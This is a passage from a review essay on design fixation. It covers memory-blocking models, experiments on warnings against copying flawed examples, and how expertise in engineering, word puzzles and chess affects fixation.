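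Smith and Tindell (1997) found blocks in an even simpler task, completing words with missing letters. Someone who has just read ANALOGY, for instance, has more trouble completing A-L--GY as ALLERGY. ANALOGY doesn't fit, but it looks so much like the answer that it keeps coming to mind.

People who try to name the American states recall fewer if an experimenter has given them some of the names as examples, according to Bilalić and colleagues. This third result is closer to the design experiments, because both tasks ask people to produce as many answers as they can after seeing at least one example.

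Many models of memory describe this competition with a simple ratio. The chance that a person recalls a particular idea on one attempt is the strength of that idea divided by the summed strengths of all the candidates:

P(i) = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the strength of idea i, meaning how readily it comes to mind for this problem, and n is the number of candidates. Suppose a designer could think of five ways to carry a bicycle on a car, each with a strength of 1. Each has a chance of 1/5, or 20 per cent. She then sees a drawing of a roof rack, one of the five, which raises that idea's strength to 4. The total is now 8, so the roof rack's chance rises to 4/8, or 50 per cent, and the chance of each other idea falls to 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. The other ideas are as strong as before, and their chances fall only because the roof rack's strength has increased.

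Suppose she makes eight separate attempts to think of an idea. With equal strengths, she would come up with an average of 4 × (1 − 0.8⁸), or about 3.3, of the four other ideas. After seeing the drawing, she would average 4 × (1 − 0.875⁸), or about 2.6, because half of her attempts would lead back to the roof rack. If recalling the roof rack also strengthens it, trying harder may not help much. If each recall added 1 to its strength, its chance of coming to mind would rise from 50 per cent to 56 after one recall and 60 after two.

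A designer who has seen a roof rack may think of it again without drawing it. If she rejects it because she has already seen it, she has wasted an attempt at a new idea, but her sketches don't show it. Memory blocking can therefore reduce fluency without increasing feature repetition, and a researcher who counts only copied features would miss it.

The formula is easier to apply to the names of states than to designs, because it assumes a fixed list of ready-made ideas, and designers also put new ideas together from parts. It's best read as a model of the start of the design process, when a designer recalls solutions she already knows.

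### Is the other idea weaker, or just outcompeted?

Some psychologists think that the losing ideas do become weaker. Their evidence comes from retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some things makes related things harder to recall. *Interactive Influence of Item Competitive Strength and Inhibition Ability on Retrieval‐Induced Forgetting* (2025) describes the usual experiment. People study pairs such as fruit–apple, fruit–strawberry and animal–tiger, then practise recalling "apple". Later they remember "strawberry" less well than "tiger", although they practised neither.

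The ratio formula can explain this if "apple" has become stronger and competes with "strawberry" but not with "tiger". The alternative explanation is inhibition, in which people suppress "strawberry" while trying to recall "apple". If so, inhibition should also help people get rid of a misleading idea. *Escaping mental fixation* cites supporting research that used the Remote Associates Test, which gives people three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). People who showed more retrieval-induced forgetting were better at overcoming fixation on the test.

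That finding is a correlation, so something else about these people could explain it. Gauselmann and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Preventing fixation*. Participants memorised a list that mixed neutral words with words that would mislead them on later problems. Half of them then practised recalling only the neutral words, which should have made them forget the misleading ones. This half did better on the problems than a control group, which showed the usual fixation. Making a misleading idea harder to recall reduced the block, as the memory account predicts.

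Experiments on suppressing misleading words have had mixed results. *Preventing fixation* also reports a study by Angello and colleagues, in which misleading words interfered less after people had practised suppressing them one at a time. But in *The role of thought suppression in building mental blocks* (2008), people who had tried to suppress a misleading word did worst on the word fragment it resembled. The results may differ because Angello's participants practised stopping a particular word when they saw its cue, whereas someone who just tries not to think of a word may have to keep checking whether she is thinking of it.

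### Brain scans and differences between people

Brain imaging has so far done little to show which of these mechanisms is responsible. In one experiment, researchers in Atlanta scanned 20 engineering undergraduates while they worked on ten design problems, five with a sketched example solution and five without. The students thought about each problem for a minute and then had 30 seconds to describe a solution aloud. On average, their solutions contained 23 per cent of the example's features when they had seen it and 15 per cent when they hadn't. The novelty and quality of the solutions did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

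With an example, the students had more activity in several areas towards the back of the brain that help people process images and locate objects. Without one, they had more activity in parts of the superior frontal gyrus, a region near the front that earlier research had linked to design problems. The activity at the back of the brain could come from seeing a drawing, because the sketch stayed on the screen for the whole minute and the problems without an example had no picture. The result therefore doesn't establish that the example replaced some of the thinking with looking. A fairer comparison would show a picture with every problem and include a solution in only some of the pictures.

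Two conference posters from 2025 examine why some people copy more than others. In *Neural Differences in Categorization Learning Can Predict Fixation to Examples*, Chrysikou, Kelly and colleagues (2025) distinguish exemplar learners, who tend to memorise particular cases, from abstraction learners, who tend to extract a general rule. They expect exemplar learners to be more prone to fixation. To test this, they give mechanical engineering and product design students learning tasks and design problems, and scan their brains while they learn to sort items into categories. In a preliminary analysis, they look for differences between the two groups in brain regions involved in learning and self-control, and test whether these differences predict copying from pictures.

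In the poster *Fixation to Pictorial Examples in Design Problem Solving*, Downie, Kelly and colleagues (2025) used behavioural tests of learning style, perception and cognitive control, and concluded only that exemplar learners "may be more susceptible to fixation". If this holds up, it would fit memory blocking well, since a designer who has memorised a drawing in detail should recall it more readily than one who has kept only the principle. It could also fit the chess explanation, because someone who remembers the details has more to look for.

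The puzzle experiment by Munoz-Rubke and colleagues has firmer results on individual differences, though for functional fixedness. Students with a better intuitive grasp of physics and better fine motor skills were less affected by misleading knowledge about the tools. Surprisingly, creativity made no difference, even though students in the creativity test listed unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe, which sounds like the skill they needed for the puzzles. Knowing how a tool would behave in a particular puzzle seems to have been more useful than being able to list many uses for an object.

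### Telling the mechanisms apart in design

Any of these mechanisms can lead a designer who has seen a roof rack to draw another one. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need results that only one of them predicts.

If practice causes fixation through Einstellung, people should fixate on their own successful method even without seeing anyone else's example, and more practice should make the fixation worse. The bridge game confirmed the first prediction, but only for a narrow kind of design problem. The Sydney experiments on familiar examples used open briefs, but they compared designers who already differed in training and may have differed in other ways too.

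Functional fixedness predicts difficulty only when a solution requires using a familiar object in a new way. It also predicts less difficulty if people first see the object outside its usual role, as when the box in Duncker's candle problem starts out empty. The rack, cup and bicycle briefs can't test either prediction because they don't supply an object to reuse.

Memory blocking predicts that fixation will weaken as the example becomes harder to recall, even if nothing else about the problem changes. Smith and Blankenship's rebus experiments support this, as do two experiments in Smith and Beda's *Old Problems in New Contexts*. Smith and Beda linked misleading clues to the context in which people first tried a set of word problems. When people later returned to the problems they had failed, they solved more of them in a new context than in the old one. The new context gave no hint about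 the answer, so it presumably helped because it didn't remind people of the clues.

Design experiments often can't test this prediction because participants can't forget an example that stays in view. The students in the Atlanta scanner could see the sketch the whole time they were thinking, and Perttula and Liikkanen's participants had the example watering devices in front of them.

Which ideas an example blocks also depends on the mechanism. In the simplest version of the ratio formula, strengthening the roof rack idea reduces the chance of every other idea by the same proportion. If the example works by directing attention, ideas that use the same parts of the problem as the example should survive, while ideas that depend on neglected parts should mostly disappear.

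The first bicycle experiment gives some evidence on this, although Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't design it to. Students who had seen the modular bicycle recorded over 80 per cent fewer non-bicycle ideas per person than the control group, but only 7 to 20 per cent fewer bicycle ideas, depending on the group. This uneven drop fits the attention account better than the simplest version of the formula. Slower recording can't easily explain it either, since an annotated sketch takes time to draw whether or not the idea is a bicycle.

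A memory theorist could reply that a drawing of one bicycle strengthens every idea connected with bicycles, which would also produce an uneven loss. To test which explanation is right, researchers could take the sketch away before people start, have them answer in words, and then test how well each person remembers the sketch. If memory is the obstacle, people who remember the sketch best should have the fewest ideas that aren't bicycles. If the sketch has changed what people think the problem is, they could forget every detail of it and still design only bicycles.

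## Why people copy flaws they have been warned about

Experimenters since Luchins have tried warning people about bad examples, with contradictory results, partly because their warnings differed so much. An experimenter can present an example without comment, point out its flaw and let people decide what to do about it, tell them not to use its features, or give only a general warning that examples restrict creativity.

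### Describing a flaw and forbidding it

Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, compared the effects of describing a flaw and telling people not to copy it. They gave 89 undergraduates at Temple University two of the 1991 problems, the bicycle rack and the coffee cup. One group saw a faulty example with a description of its flaws. Another saw a faulty example with instructions not to reproduce its flaws. A control group saw no example. The students worked one at a time and thought aloud while they sketched.

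The researchers scored the designs for physical resemblance to the example, looser resemblance by analogy, copied elements, the flaws they had pointed out, and other flaws. Across these measures, students who had only read about the flaws were more fixated than either other group. Telling students to avoid the flaws eliminated the effect.

*Following the wrong footsteps*, the journal article on this research, makes the weaker claim that such instructions can reduce fixation. It adds a second experiment, with 60 people who did not think aloud, and reaches the same conclusion. This is a useful check because thinking aloud might have made the students in the first experiment unusually careful about following instructions.

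No group in the first experiment saw a faulty example without comment, so the experiment can't show whether describing the flaws reduced fixation, only that a measurable amount remained. The instruction brought the designs' similarity to the example down to about the control group's level, but not below it.

### Warnings that name nothing

Luchins told some of the people solving his water-jar problems "don't be blind", without mentioning the long method or any other. The warning still reduced the Einstellung effect by about 55 per cent, according to *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020).

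Neroni and Crilly's own general warning had no such success. They had 35 people read a short online lecture on fixation, which used the water jars as its main illustration. Participants had to answer five questions about it correctly before continuing, and the researchers then asked them to keep the lesson in mind. Next came a series of letter mazes, in which participants looked for a path of words across a grid of 36 letters. Each of the first six mazes had only a ten-letter solution. The seventh also had a six-letter solution, and the task was to find the shortest path.

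In the warned group, 94 per cent used the long path, compared with 92 per cent of the 38 people in the control group. Because most of the control group fixated, an effective warning could have produced a clear drop. People who had first seen evidence of their own fixation did better.

Luchins warned people about the problems they were solving, while Neroni and Crilly's readers had to apply a lesson about jars to a puzzle about letters. This difference may explain why only Luchins's warning worked, but the experiments were nearly eighty years apart and differed in many other ways.

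In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) tested a general warning on an open-ended task, one with no single best answer. In their third experiment, 80 psychology students drew creatures for an imaginary planet. Three groups of 20 first looked at example creatures with four legs, antennae and a tail for 90 seconds, while a control group of 20 saw no examples. The researchers gave one of the three groups no further instructions. They told another that the examples were among the best ideas people had had, and asked for ideas like them. They told the third that such examples "restrict people's creativity" and asked for ideas as different from them as possible.

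For each student, the researchers averaged the shares of creatures with antennae, with a tail and with four legs. The average was 16 per cent in the control group, 25 per cent in the group without instructions, 33 per cent among students who had been warned and 44 per cent among those who had been encouraged to produce similar ideas. The warned group scored higher than the group without instructions, but the difference was not significant. Most of it came from tails, which appeared on 53 per cent of the warned students' creatures and 34 per cent of those drawn without instructions. The figures for legs and antennae were almost the same in both groups.

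Smith and colleagues asked whether people copy examples because they think the experimenter expects it. If so, a request to differ should have stopped the copying, and a request to conform should have added little. But people who were asked to differ still copied, and those who were asked to conform copied considerably more. Smith and colleagues concluded that people copy unintentionally, because they remember the examples.

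The experiment is good evidence against that suspicion but weaker evidence about warnings. Students without instructions scored only 9 percentage points above the control group, a marginal difference. A warning that halved that difference would have moved the average by 4 or 5 points, which is very hard to detect with 20 people in a group. Students could also easily satisfy the request without giving up any particular feature, since a creature can be very unlike the examples and still have a tail.

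### Five strengths of instruction

Smith and colleagues gave their encouraged and warned groups different descriptions of the examples as well as different instructions. Vasconcelos and colleagues separated the instructions from the descriptions in their bicycle experiments, which involved 303 first-year engineering students in total. Everyone who saw a sketch read the same introduction to it, and only the next sentence varied, from "make sure you do not use features from this example" to an equally firm demand to use them.

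The table gives the share of ideas that contained at least one of the five parts the researchers were tracking in each bicycle.

| Instruction about the example's features | Modular bicycle | Telescopic bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure you do not use them | 8% | 64% |
| Avoid using them | 21% | 38% |
| No instruction | 11% | 36% |
| Consider using them | 44% | 64% |
| Make sure you use them | 57% | 62% |
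| Control group (no example) | 12% | 36% |

Encouragement raised the share from 11 per cent to 44 or 57 per cent with the modular bicycle, depending on how firmly the researchers put it. The increase with the telescopic bicycle was smaller but still clear. Taken together, the two discouraging instructions had no significant effect in either experiment compared with giving no instruction. The researchers also found no significant difference between a polite request and a strict one.

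Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that positive instructions may be more effective than negative ones. Their first experiment is a poor test of this because copying was already so low without instructions that it had little room to fall (a floor effect). Only four ideas in that condition contained any part of the modular bicycle, and repetition was no higher than baseline, so a ban had no extra copying to remove, while encouragement could raise copying to as much as 100 per cent.

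The second experiment is more informative. Students again used these parts no more often than people who had never seen the sketch, but they used them no less often either. Because 36 per cent is well above zero, their use could have fallen below that baseline if they had taken the ban literally.

Some participants may not have realised they were breaking a rule, because the researchers had not listed the features to avoid. A student who draws a seat post that slides up and down may think of it as something bicycles have, not as a feature of the example sketch.

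The 64 per cent under the strictest ban is surprising because it equals the highest figure among the encouraged groups, although Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the discouraged groups as similar to those without instructions. Their tests compared the number of such ideas per student, and on that measure the gap looks smaller, at about 0.8 under the strict ban and 0.5 without instructions. A ban might backfire by drawing attention to the features it forbids, and the higher score in Smith and colleagues' warned group is consistent with this. But neither increase was significant, and the group given the same strict ban with the modular bicycle had the lowest score in the table, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

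### Copying under a ban

Telling people not to copy an example's flaws may reduce copying even if it doesn't stop it. Testing this requires comparing a group that sees the example with the instruction to a group that sees it without. Some of the best-known demonstrations that people copy despite such instructions don't include both groups.

Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999), in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*, taught students invented words for familiar things. The words in each category followed a pattern. The words for fruits, for example, had one syllable and three letters and ended in D. The students then had to invent words for two more things in the same category, without copying or using any aspect of the words they had seen. On average, their new words fitted 37 per cent of the pattern, compared with 16 per cent for students who had seen no examples.

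In another experiment, Marsh and colleagues left the example words on the screen for about half of the 44 participants while they invented their own, so that they could check what to avoid. These participants later remembered more of the patterns than those who had worked from memory (53 per cent against 43), but this did not help them avoid the patterns. The two groups' own words fitted the patterns to almost the same degree (29 and 28 per cent).

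All the students who saw examples in these experiments were told not to copy them, so nobody knows how much they would have copied without the ban. The coffee cup experiment seems to have the same limit, since the design brief itself banned straws and mouthpieces. Ward, Patterson and colleagues list further tasks, including the design of new carpets, in which examples influenced people who had been told not to copy them. These results show that people copy despite a ban, though the ban may still have reduced how much they copied.

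An earlier experiment by Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997) compared strict and lenient instructions not to repeat previous ideas. The strict instructions reduced copying significantly, but a substantial amount remained. This fits most of the other results, including people's continued copying of the mouthpieces. Chrysikou and Weisberg's finding that an instruction eliminated fixation is the hardest to reconcile with the rest, and they make a weaker claim in their later article.

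Differences in wording account for some of the remaining disagreement. Perttula and Sipilä (2007) asked people to use examples to awaken thoughts but not to reproduce them "as such". They still found repetition, and reviewers count the experiment among the failures. But a designer who borrows one part and changes everything else has arguably followed that instruction. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because Yilmaz, Seifert and Gonzalez (2010) found less repetition with a rather similar instruction. They told people that the examples were there to explain a method and should not reappear in their own designs.

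### A list of ideas to avoid

Researchers in Chicago tested whether naming the unwanted ideas helps. They gave 144 undergraduates three minutes to think of unusual uses for a car tyre. The researchers chose five common answers as examples: a swing, a seat, a weight for exercise, a flower planter and something to roll downhill in.

A quarter of the students saw the five ideas and were told to avoid them. Another quarter saw them simply as examples. The rest saw no examples, and half of them were told to avoid ideas that many other people would think of. Comparing these groups separates the effect of seeing the examples from the effect of the instruction, which most of the design experiments cannot do.

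The researchers counted a use as original if it made up no more than 1 per cent of all the answers. Students who had both the list and the general instruction produced the most original uses. Those who had only the list, only the instruction, or neither did not differ significantly from one another.

The figures for repetition follow a similar order. Students who had neither the list nor the instruction gave about two of the five common uses. The general instruction lowered this to about 1.5, the list alone to about 0.9, and the two together to about 0.4. Even without an instruction, seeing the common ideas made people less likely to repeat them. Everyone in the experiment knew the aim was to find unusual uses, so an idea on the screen was already of little value. A student designing a coffee cup has less reason to avoid what she has seen, because a familiar cup that works is a good answer.

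The result changed when the researchers showed another 144 students photographs of the five uses rather than verbal descriptions. Among students given no instruction, those who saw the photographs had fewer original ideas than those who saw no examples. Telling students to avoid the pictured uses brought originality back to roughly the normal level but no higher. Chrysikou and Weisberg's instruction, which also accompanied pictures, had similarly limited success.

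Both Chicago experiments used a single object and a very short time limit. The comparison between words and pictures is also loose, because they were tested in separate experiments and a photograph of a tyre swing contains far more than the words "tyre swing". But within each experiment, participants were randomly assigned, so it is reasonable to credit the instruction with the improvement over the list or photographs alone.

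### What decides whether a warning works

People often overlook written instructions that come with an example, and Vasconcelos and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the conflict. Their results count against it, because the encouraging instructions had a large effect even though they were in the same place as the discouraging ones and almost the same length. Unless students somehow read only the encouraging instructions, inattention can't explain why the discouraging ones failed.

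Whether a warning names what to avoid explains more of the results. The Chicago students who had a list did better than those who had only a general instruction. The fixation lecture and the request for very different creatures didn't name specific features to avoid, and both failed. There are exceptions. Luchins's warning named nothing specific but worked, while Jansson and Smith warned against straws and mouthpieces and still got designs that used them. Luchins's warning may have worked partly because people who doubt their method for solving a puzzle can immediately check whether a shorter one works. Designers can't check a sketch that way, so they have more need to know exactly what is wrong with it.

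The kind of feature may matter too. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people recognise concrete features, such as an hourglass-shaped frame, more easily than abstract ones, such as the principle of building a bicycle from interchangeable parts. In the first experiment, encouragement greatly increased the use of concrete parts. But it didn't increase the share of modular ideas, which was 12 or 13 per cent among encouraged students, 13 per cent among those given no instructions and 18 per cent in the control group. People who can't recognise a principle well enough to copy it when asked will presumably also struggle to avoid it.

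The telescopic bicycle complicates this, because encouragement roughly doubled the share of telescopic ideas, from 22 per cent to 42 or 45. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that extending parts are easier to recognise than modularity. The concrete and the abstract are also hard to separate here, since a student who copies an extending tube has very nearly copied the telescopic principle too. The two experiments therefore suggest that a feature has to be easy to recognise, but they can't show that abstraction itself is the obstacle.

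Smith and colleagues proposed that people cannot keep the examples from coming to mind. If that were the full explanation, no instruction should work well, yet the instructions in Chicago and at Temple did. In the photograph experiment, students told to avoid the pictured uses later recalled fewer of them than students given no such instruction. They may have suppressed the ideas, or they may only have paid less attention to the pictures.

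Marsh and colleagues put the failure at a later stage, when an old idea has come to mind and the person, absorbed in inventing, fails to check where it came from. Their 1997 experiments support this. Small groups suggested ways to improve their university and reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to contribute ideas that nobody had suggested before, and about 20 per cent of those ideas were repeats. Yet when asked who had suggested each idea on a list, people mistook an old idea for a new one of their own at most a few per cent of the time. They knew enough to catch most of their repeats but didn't use that knowledge while inventing.

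This account also explains why naming a flaw should help, since a person can check a sketch for a straw much more easily than for a lack of originality. And it explains why encouragement to use a feature is easier to follow than a ban on it. A student can use the feature by copying it from the sketch once, but to avoid it she has to compare every idea with the sketch, and she fails if she lapses once.

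It also implies that people will overlook anything they don't think of as a feature, such as the fact that the example is a bicycle. Even in the four discouraged groups, between 85 and 92 per cent of the ideas were bicycles, far more than in the control group. Students trying to obey could check that their frame, wheels and saddle all differed from those in the sketch and still submit a bicycle.

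## Whether expertise protects designers

A student who has never made a disposable cup may not realise that a straw through the lid will leak. An experienced engineer probably will, and she also knows other ways to drink from a closed cup, so she should find it easier to resist a faulty example. But she may have used one of those other ways for years, and a solution that comes to mind easily tends to make others harder to think of.

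*Understanding Fixation* (Viswanathan and Linsey, 2011) describes how expertise could either protect designers from fixation or contribute to it. Designers store ideas from the devices they study, so an experienced designer has more ideas to draw on when she meets a new problem. But most of those ideas come from her own field, so she may keep returning to a small subset of the possible solutions.

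The ratio formula for memory blocking shows how expertise can both weaken and strengthen fixation in the same person. The designer in the roof-rack example knew five ways to carry a bicycle, and seeing the drawing gave the roof rack a 50 per cent chance of coming to mind next. For an expert who knew twenty ways, the same drawing would give it a chance of only 4/23, or 17 per cent. But if the expert has designed roof racks for years, the idea may have a strength of 16 instead of 4 once she has seen the drawing. Its chance is then 16/35, or 46 per cent, which is almost as high as for the designer who knew only five ways.

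### What a discipline teaches

Designers with similar amounts of training can differ in what they learned. Purcell and Gero reviewed a series of experiments on fixation in 1996. The main contrast, according to Viswanathan and Linsey's summary, was that mechanical engineers fixated on the examples and industrial designers did not. Purcell and Gero proposed that designers fixate when an example's principles match those of their discipline, which Purcell and colleagues had also suggested to explain their 1993 results.

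Another explanation is that industrial designers learn to look for something new. *Idea fixation in design* links the difference to educational programmes that train them to produce as many novel ideas as possible. Viswanathan and Linsey add that engineering science courses often teach students the opposite habit of identifying the core of a problem and concentrating on it.

These explanations predict different results for an example that comes from industrial design. Industrial designers should fixate on it if fixation depends on the example matching their field, but should resist it as well as they resist an engineer's example if their training in novelty protects them. The 1993 experiment can't show which explanation is right because nobody fixated on its second picture.

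Later work favours the match explanation, though not decisively. Agogué and colleagues ran an experiment with 142 participants, reported in *Understanding fixation effects in creativity*, and found that different populations fixated in different ways. A group that escapes one example may therefore not be generally resistant. In *Designing with examples*, Viswanathan and Linsey found that people fixated more on an example's features when they were familiar with them. Warnings worked for relatively unfamiliar features but failed for familiar ones, so they are least likely to help experts with the features they know best.

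People also choose their discipline, so engineers and industrial designers may have differed before training. Chrysikou and colleagues are testing one such difference, the tendency to memorise examples instead of extracting a rule from them.

### Design academics and a peanut sheller

People who study and teach design ought to be especially resistant to design fixation, because they know methods for generating ideas and many have watched students get stuck. Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010) tested such a group at a workshop in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design Faculty*. Most of the participants were engineering academics, and most had worked in industry for at least a year.

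The participants had 45 minutes to design machines that could shell peanuts quickly without electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa. Each machine had to be cheap and easy to make, and it had to leave the nuts intact. The researchers offered a prize for the largest number of solutions.

The 9 people in the control group saw only the brief. Another 12 also saw a drawing of a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells. The press was complicated and expensive, and gave the user little control over damage to the nuts. All the participants knew enough engineering to recognise these faults.

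The remaining 10 people saw the same drawing and a sheet of aids. The sheet divided the job into functions, such as removing the shell and separating it from the nut. It suggested analogies, including husking, scaling a fish and peeling, and listed energy sources such as wind, animals and rainwater stored at a height. It also gave the result of a rough calculation: shelling many peanuts at once takes much more force than shelling a few. (The researchers excluded three other people who had briefly seen this sheet before moving to a different group.)

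The table compares the group that saw only the example with each of the others. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Measure | Example group compared with control group | Example group compared with aids group |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | Fewer (p ≈ 0.02) | Fewer, not significant |
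| Times example features appeared | More (no separate p-value) | More (no separate p-value) |
| Share of the example's features used at least once | Higher (p = 0.02) | Higher (p = 0.08) |
| Share of designs with a petrol engine | Higher (no separate p-value) | Higher (p ≈ 0.08) |
| Different energy sources | Fewer, not significant | Fewer (p = 0.09) |

The three groups differed overall in the number of times features appeared (p = 0.03), but the researchers did not test which groups differed from each other. The overall result for petrol engines was at the threshold for significance (p = 0.05).

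The left-hand column is fairly good evidence that the example fixated these academics, but its rows overlap. Viswanathan and Linsey, who used the same measure in their later study, explain that the count of distinct ideas left out any that reused parts of the example. A low count could therefore mean that someone had few ideas or that many of their ideas came from the example. The petrol engines are stronger evidence, because they were a poor choice for the setting and participants copied them anyway.

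Linsey and colleagues write that the aids clearly reduced fixation, but their evidence is weaker than that. Every measure moved in the right direction, but none of the direct comparisons in the right-hand column reached the usual threshold for significance. The groups were small, and the number of times a participant used a feature of the example ranged from 1 to 43. A real benefit could easily have failed to reach significance under these conditions, but the results don't establish one. The control group still had the most ideas on average, so the aids did not fully make up for having seen the press.

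Afterwards, the researchers asked the two groups that had seen the press whether it had influenced them, and both thought it had. Those who had seen only the press leaned towards calling its influence positive, while those who also had the aids were unsure, but the difference was not significant.

Linsey and colleagues conclude that even people who study design "do not know when they are being influenced". Their survey supports a narrower claim, that participants noticed an influence but mostly misjudged whether it was good for them. The mistake is understandable, because designers can see the ideas they got from a drawing but not the ones they would have had without it. The researchers also didn't rate the quality of the designs, so the example may have helped in ways they did not measure.

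### Students on the same problem

The experiment with academics shows that experts can still become fixated, but it can't show whether expertise reduces fixation, because no beginners took part. Viswanathan and Linsey therefore gave the peanut problem to 19 final-year engineering students at Texas A&M University. They used the same three conditions, with 6 students in the control group, 7 who saw the press, and 6 who saw the press and also had the aids.

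The academics had many more ideas than the students. Even the academics who had seen the press had more than the students who had not (p < 0.04), so seeing a bad example reduced the number of ideas by less than experience increased it.

Students used the example's features to a similar extent in all three groups. Those who had never seen the press came up with most of its features, because the researchers had built it from common solutions. The students' repetition above baseline was therefore close to zero. This is more likely because they began with the same obvious ideas, with or without a drawing, than because they resisted the example.

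Viswanathan and Linsey's data do not justify their conclusion that experts "appear to fixate more". Academics who saw the example repeated more of its features than academics who didn't, and students showed no such increase, but the researchers didn't test whether these two effects differ. When they analysed both sets of data together, no comparison of repeated features was significant, apparently including the one between academics with and without the example.

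The scoring was also a problem because one rater scored the academics and another scored the students. When the researchers checked the two raters' agreement, their scores differed by 38 per cent for the number of ideas and 55 per cent for repeated features. The researchers acknowledge that this could have biased the results. In addition, only the academics were competing for a prize. The gap in the number of ideas is large enough to be believable, but the comparison of fixation is too unreliable to show which group was more fixated.

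### When knowledge suggests the wrong answer

The clearest evidence that knowledge can hinder problem solving comes from word puzzles. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, argues that extensive knowledge can confine people to the wrong part of a problem, much as practice does in the water-jar experiments. She used a version of the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for a word that goes with three others.

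*Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997) describes two experiments with this task. The words appeared one at a time. A baseball fan who sees "plate" is likely to think of "home plate". If the next words are "broken" and "rest", "home" is the right answer. If they are "broken" and "shot", "home" fits "plate" and "broken" but not "shot", and the answer is "glass".

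In the first experiment, 24 students solved such puzzles and later took a test of baseball knowledge. The half who knew more about baseball and the half who knew less each solved 50 per cent of the neutral puzzles, which had nothing to do with the game. On the misleading puzzles, the more knowledgeable half solved 15 per cent and the other half 40 per cent. A general difference in ability can't easily explain this gap, because the two halves did equally well on the neutral puzzles.

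The second experiment compared the effects of knowledge and recent exposure. Half of the 40 participants first practised forming phrases with the wrong answers. Among people who knew little about baseball, this practice reduced success on the misleading puzzles from 46 to 32 per cent. It had no significant effect on the more knowledgeable people, who solved 27 per cent without it and 36 per cent with it. Wiley argues that their knowledge had already brought the wrong answers to mind, so the practice added nothing.

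A break between two attempts also helped only people who knew little. Those who knew more improved more when they tried again immediately. Wiley's explanation is that a recently seen wrong answer fades during a break, but people who know more think of it again as soon as they reread the puzzle. If the same is true in design, taking away a drawing could help a beginner think of other solutions but do little for someone who keeps returning to the same solution from experience.

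These puzzles are very different from professional design. "High knowledge" meant at least 15 correct answers out of 45, and nobody in either experiment scored above 33, so the participants were fans at most. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, also object that knowing baseball doesn't make someone an expert in word association. They make a similar objection to a study in which waitresses and bartenders misjudged the angle of the water in a tilted glass, because serving drinks is a different skill. Wiley cautions that her results may not apply to experts working on problems in their own fields.

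Wiley cites a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues that is harder to dismiss in this way. Participants read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, and expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. Applying tax law is what accountants do, and their usual practice seems to have interfered with applying the exception.

### Grandmasters and ordinary experts

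To test people within their own field, Bilalić and colleagues used chess. Their first experiment used the familiar five-move checkmate and the three-move one from the eye-movement study. The players ranged from candidate masters, who are far above the average tournament player, through masters and international masters to grandmasters.

All the players noticed the familiar mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Every grandmaster found the three-move win, as did 50 per cent of the international masters, 18 per cent of the masters and none of the candidate masters. Those who missed it found it once the researchers removed the familiar solution, so they had the necessary knowledge. They had also searched for around eight or nine seconds, compared with about seven for the grandmasters, so giving up early doesn't explain the difference.

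International masters who saw the position with the familiar mate did slightly worse than players about three standard deviations weaker who saw it without that mate. Other chess experts did not expect such a large effect. When Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 of them both solutions, the experts predicted that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

In a second experiment, players had to find the best move in positions closer to ordinary play. On the four harder positions, international masters and grandmasters found it 92 per cent of the time, masters 69 per cent and candidate masters 35 per cent. On a fifth, easier position, everyone in these groups found it. Resistance therefore depended on both the player's rank and how hard the better move was for that player.

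This is the best evidence that greater expertise can protect people from fixation, and it also shows how much expertise they may need. Bilalić and colleagues attribute the protection to more finely differentiated knowledge. A grandmaster knows more patterns and can retrieve the rarer solution in the few seconds she spends checking the obvious one. A designer may know the alternatives equally well but has less reason to look for them. The chess players knew they had to find the shortest win or the best move, whereas a design brief seldom implies that there is a better solution than the one already sketched.

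### Varied experience and past failures

Crilly interviewed thirteen professional designers for *Fixation and creativity in concept development* (2015). They thought that experience of varied solutions discouraged fixation, while experience of earlier design failures encouraged it. They also thought the client, the team, the organisation's culture and the activities in a project could encourage or discourage it.

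Learning from a failure can also cause fixation. A designer whose plastic hinge once broke may rule out plastic hinges for good, even after better plastics become available. The third chess experiment showed a similar effect. Twelve specialists in a particular line of play correctly rejected a standard plan because of one detail in the position. The next position still had that detail, but other changes had made it harmless, and the plan was now the best one. Only four players chose it, all of them grandmasters. Most of the others thought of the plan but dismissed it.

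Interviews only show what designers believe, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the peanut experiment, design academics misjudged an influence they had felt less than an hour before. Designers also can't report fixation they never noticed. Still, the professionals' view of varied experience fits the rest of the evidence. Varied experience would give a designer more alternatives without making any one of them dominant, and the ratio formula predicts the least blocking in that situation.

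Expertise seems to protect people from fixation when they know the less obvious solutions almost as well as the usual one and something prompts them to keep looking. This is reasonably well established for chess but still mostly an inference for open-ended design. Long practice with one kind of solution doesn't protect designers when the example is of that kind, and it may make fixation worse. The Sydney experiments and the work on familiar features both support this, but neither compares designers who differ only in how varied their experience is. The firmest result for design is that professional engineers and design academics have both copied from poor examples, so seniority alone is no reason to assume that a designer has searched widely.

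## When examples help and when they narrow the search

Researchers chose many of the examples so far, such as a leaking coffee cup and a petrol-powered peanut press, to hinder designers. Designers also look at good designs and at designs for quite different problems, which may help them. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) investigated this in *Fixation or inspiration?*, a meta-analysis of 43 design studies.

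People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories, as fixation research predicts, but their ideas were also more novel. The more people copied, the better their ideas tended to be. Examples improved novelty and quality most when they were few and uncommon, and Sio and colleagues concluded that a single uncommon example helps most.

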